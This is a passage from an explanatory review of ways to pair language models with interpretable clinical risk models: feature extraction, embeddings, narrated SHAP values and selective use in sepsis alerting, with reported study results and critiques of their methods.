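| Round | AUROC | Problem the team found | Change for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked about a "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn of from the scan. Another asked whether the note mentioned a coma score. | Remove patients with earlier scan results and ask about the patient, not the note |
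| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Accept a question only if its weight has the medically expected sign |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUROC was 0.93 at one hospital campus and 0.71 at the other | Give the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | The gap between campuses was smaller (0.93 and 0.80) | None |

The first model had the highest AUROC but was the least usable, because it partly relied on scan results that doctors would not have when deciding whether to scan. The team could see this because the model was five lines long. The final questions cover loss of consciousness (weight 1.58), altered mental status (0.73), headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08) and normal gait (−0.22).

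PECARN, the rule emergency doctors use most for this decision, had an AUROC of 0.75 on the same notes, and a model built from a one-time list of expert suggestions had 0.88. PECARN's designers aimed to miss as few injuries as possible, so AUROC is not the fairest measure of it. Feng and colleagues' model still did better when they compared the models at equal sensitivity.

The rule about signs is a simple way to use a language model's medical knowledge as a prior, an expectation set before looking at the data. It would have blocked the finding that asthma protects pneumonia patients, because that finding contradicts medical knowledge. It would also block a surprising pattern that was true, so a team should review what the rule rejects.

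The model's raw predicted risks would be much too high in an emergency department, so they need correction before use. The study started with 400 injured and 400 uninjured children, but far fewer than half of such children in an emergency department have a brain injury.

Building the model takes many language-model calls because the agent has to answer each candidate question for hundreds of patients. Once the model is built, a doctor can answer the five questions at the bedside and add up the weights without further calls. If the hospital wants the answers filled in automatically from the notes, it again needs feature extraction and has to check for the same errors.

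### Embeddings and specialized record models

Some systems run a language model on every patient's record to produce an embedding, a list of numbers from which a trained classifier predicts the risk. In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) wrote each patient's coded record as a plain list of descriptions and values. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open model, converted the list into 4,096 numbers, and a logistic regression used them to predict the outcome.

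They compared this with CLMBR-T-Base, a much smaller neural network trained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. The 15 tasks came from EHRSHOT, whose patients are also from Stanford, so CLMBR-T-Base had the advantage of being tested on data from the institution where it was trained. The classical comparison was boosted trees trained on counts of diagnoses, drugs and test results.

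| Model | Average AUROC, EHRSHOT | Average AUROC, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model embeddings with logistic regression | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| Specialized record model with logistic regression | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Counts with boosted trees | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Both kinds of embedding together | 0.788 | Not reported |

The differences on EHRSHOT are small compared with their uncertainty, so they give a hospital with plenty of labels little reason to replace counts with embeddings.

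The language model's main advantage is that it needs only the description of a medical code. In the UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers, only 16% of the codes matched one that the specialized model had learned, and the mapping took about two weeks. With only the matching codes, the language model's AUROC fell from 0.751 to 0.743, so about half of its lead over the specialized model came from the additional codes.

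Embeddings also helped when labels were scarce. With eight patients who had the outcome and eight who did not, they were significantly better than counts on eight of the 15 EHRSHOT tasks and worse on none. With 64 of each, they were better on one task and worse on two. In the smallest samples, embeddings had a smaller advantage over the specialized model, and were better on four EHRSHOT tasks and worse on one, according to the *Author Correction* (2026). Hegselmann and colleagues had first reported that they were better on two and worse on none, but those figures were for the UK Biobank.

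The study also prompted Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size and family, to answer "yes" or "no". Its average AUROC was 0.611 with no solved cases in the prompt and 0.636 with two. A classifier trained on embeddings from 128 patients of each class reached 0.733. For structured data, a classifier trained on even a modest number of labels predicts better than a prompt without labels.

The language model took 21 hours and 49 minutes to convert the benchmark's records, and the specialized model took 6 minutes, both on eight Nvidia H200 processors. The language model converted more than 1.1 million records, so it would need little more than a minute for 1,000 patients on that hardware. For a hospital without such processors, the hardware would be a bigger obstacle than the running time.

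The last step is a logistic regression, but its weights do not explain its predictions. Each clinical fact may affect thousands of the 4,096 input numbers at once, so a weight of 0.3 on the 2,017th number does not show the effect of lactate or age. Rotating the input numbers, and the weights to match, would also give completely different coefficients but exactly the same risk for every patient.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a clinical language model that predicts death, to try to recover named features from inside it. One feature that raised the predicted risk responded to palliative care, which is plausible. Another responded to a soft abdomen, a normal finding, and some tracked the layout of the note. The labels give an auditor something to question, but they also came from a language model, and a doctor cannot add up the features to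 calculate the patient's risk.

### Putting SHAP values into words

The language model can also come last, after a classical model has computed the risk and SHAP has divided it among the inputs. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) argues for this order because a ranked list of variables, even an exact one, does not give clinicians the account of the illness that they use to check a prediction or discuss it with colleagues.

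In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the risk and SHAP values improve what a language model writes about intensive care patients. An XGBoost model with an AUROC of 0.829 predicted death. GPT-4o then wrote a report for each of 120 patients, covering the risk factors, further tests, treatment and follow-up. Its input was either the patient's values alone, the values with the predicted risk, or both of these with the SHAP values. The reports received scores from 0 to 100:

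| Prompt | Values only | With predicted risk | With risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed instructions | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Replacing the simple prompt with the conversation raised the score by 20 points, while adding the risk and SHAP values raised it by 1 to 5. GPT-4o could evidently write nearly as good a report without knowing what XGBoost had predicted, so most of the text must come from general medical knowledge. This is a reason to doubt that the report explains XGBoost's prediction.

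Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the reports. Its scores agreed closely with clinicians' on an earlier set of 90 reports (intraclass correlation 0.979), but those reports came from three prompts of very different quality, which inflates the correlation. The correlation does not establish that Claude can detect a real difference of one point. The scores also measure how useful and complete a report looks, not whether it matches the XGBoost model or improves a doctor's decisions.

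Cost is a minor issue here. At the prices Yeh and colleagues list, the text of one report costs about 3 cents with GPT-4o and about a quarter of a cent with gpt-oss-120b, which scored higher. Each report took between 18 and 97 seconds, depending on the model.

The harder problem is deciding who checks the wording. SHAP might attribute a large share of the woman's predicted risk to the ventilator because ventilated patients are sicker. Writing this as "the ventilator is increasing her risk of death" would make it a causal claim, and a tired reader could take it as a reason to remove the ventilator.

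Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, predicted poor pain control after abdominal surgery in 197 patients. The language model that explained the predictions received only the patient's values, the predicted risk and the contribution of each input. Its instructions prohibited new diagnoses, treatment advice and causal claims, and people checked every explanation against the original numbers. The paper describes the explanations as consistent with those numbers but does not report the number of corrections.

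Even a perfect check of the wording would have missed two problems with the numbers. The study calls its contributions SHAP-based, but it calculated them by scrambling one input at a time and recording how much the predicted risk changed. When inputs interact, these changes may not add up to the prediction. In the earlier model, for example, a patient with features A and B has a risk of 60%, against 10% with neither. Removing only A lowers the risk by 30 points and removing only B lowers it by 40, which adds up to 70 points, although removing both lowers it by 50.

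The explanations also depended on how the researchers defined the outcome. They had originally counted pain control as poor if a patient had high pain after 24 hours or had needed extra painkillers. When they counted only high pain, the AUROC of one of their best models, AdaBoost, fell from 0.799 to 0.566, and the new ranking of inputs had almost no correlation with the old one (−0.09). A language model would describe either ranking equally fluently, although the second comes from a model that predicts barely better than chance.

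A program can check that the text has the right numbers, in the right order and with the right signs. It cannot easily check the medical commentary, which is the reason for using a language model. A hospital that wants only the numbers in words could instead use a fixed template, such as "Lactate of 4.0 mmol/L: adds 8 percentage points", which leaves no room for invented content.

Using a language model to narrate a classical model's prediction does not change the prediction. In the kidney injury study, the language model instead received XGBoost's SHAP features and made its own prediction, and this combination was less accurate than XGBoost alone.

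### Running the language model only on uncertain cases

A hospital can also use the language model only for patients whose predicted risk is close to the decision threshold. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented example, COMPOSER-LLM, which predicts sepsis in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego.

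The starting point is COMPOSER, an earlier model that gives each patient a sepsis score every hour from structured data. COMPOSER is a neural network rather than a classical model, so it is no easier to interpret than boosted trees, but a regression could replace it. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) reports that COMPOSER already handled one kind of uncertainty by marking patients who are too unlike its training data as indeterminate instead of scoring them.

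COMPOSER-LLM adds a different test for scores near the threshold:

1. A score of 0.75 or more triggers an alert without the language model, and a score below 0.5 triggers nothing.
2. For scores in between, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, searches the notes for about 50 signs and symptoms. It looks for each one three times, and the majority answer counts.
3. A formula based on Bayes' theorem uses the signs to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure.
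4. The system sends an alert if sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

| System | Patients with sepsis flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone, past records | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| COMPOSER, then Mixtral asked directly about sepsis, past records | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| COMPOSER-LLM, past records | 72.1% | 52.9% |
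| COMPOSER alone, live data | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| COMPOSER-LLM, live data | 70.8% | 58.2% |

The live test covered 754 emergency visits over six weeks in 2024, including 139 with sepsis. Both systems found about 98 of the 139, but false alarms fell from roughly 290 patients to 70. As in the dementia study, the language model did much better when used to find individual signs than when used to make the diagnosis.

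The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the study scored alerts differently for patients with and without sepsis. When a patient had sepsis, an alert counted as correct if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but when a patient did not, an alert counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. A nurse would still have received an alert when sepsis ranked second to fifth, so the count of false alarms may leave out some needless ones. The study also included only patients whose COMPOSER score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, so the 70.8% does not count patients with sepsis whose score never did.

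Two of the researchers reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. They conclude that the alert would have benefited these patients. It might have, but if the suspicion was already in the chart, the treating doctors may not have needed an alert. No alerts reached the nurses, so the study could not show whether the system changes treatment or saves lives.

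Shashikumar and colleagues report an average of only ten calls a day to the language-model service. If one call covers the full check of one patient, each call would require about 150 separate runs of Mixtral, or about 1,500 runs a day. Selective use reduces the number of patients who need the language model, but each check still requires the same amount of computation.

For the woman with sepsis, suppose the hospital keeps the original regression and uses a language model to look for the five note features only when the predicted risk is between 4% and 15%. Her predicted risk is 20%, so the language model does not run, and the team plans the early conversation without it. If she had a lactate of 2 and no ventilator, her predicted risk would be 7%. The language model would then run and find the cancer, which would raise her predicted risk to 15%, above the 10% threshold.

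The lower limit of the range should be based on the weights. Advanced cancer would raise a 4% risk to only about 9%, so finding it would not change the decision. Finding several features together could change it, which is a reason to use a wider range.

If 150 of every 1,000 patients fall within the range, running the language model three times for each of the five features takes 2,250 calls, compared with 15,000 when it runs for everyone. This saves about $26 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The staff time saved could matter more, because people would check 150 sets of answers instead of 1,000.

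However, selective use can miss patients whose most serious findings are recorded only in the notes. Their predicted risk can be low because those findings are missing from the classical model's data, so the language model never runs. A hospital can measure how often this happens by also running the language model on a random sample of low-risk patients.

### What remains inspectable in each design

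The call counts below assume one prediction per patient, five note features and 15% of patients in the uncertain range.

| Design | What the language model does | What computes the risk | What people can inspect | Calls per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | Answers set questions about the notes | A readable classifier | The equation, and each answer against the notes | 1,000 to 15,000 |
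| Building the model once | Proposes questions or inputs | A readable classifier | The whole model | None, if staff enter the answers |
| Embeddings | Converts the record into numbers | A classifier trained on those numbers | The record and the test results, but not the reasons | 1,000 |
| Narrated SHAP | Puts the risk and SHAP values into words | A classical model | The SHAP values, and the text against them | 1,000, or 5,000 for a five-turn conversation |
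| Selective use | Checks the notes of uncertain patients | A classical model, with a revised risk for some patients | The first model if it is readable, and each answer against the notes | 150 to 2,250 |

A hospital can combine several of these approaches. It could use a language model to help choose five questions, have clinicians review them, and extract the answers from the notes only for patients near the threshold. Every risk estimate would come from an equation that a doctor can follow, and the language model's remaining errors would concern facts that someone can check in the notes.

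All five designs still need patients with recorded outcomes, because each relies on a trained model to compute the risk. Embeddings can start to help once there are eight patients with each outcome, but a hospital with no recorded outcomes cannot use any of these designs to build its own model. It can use a published risk score if one fits its patients, or prompt a language model whose answers it cannot yet check.
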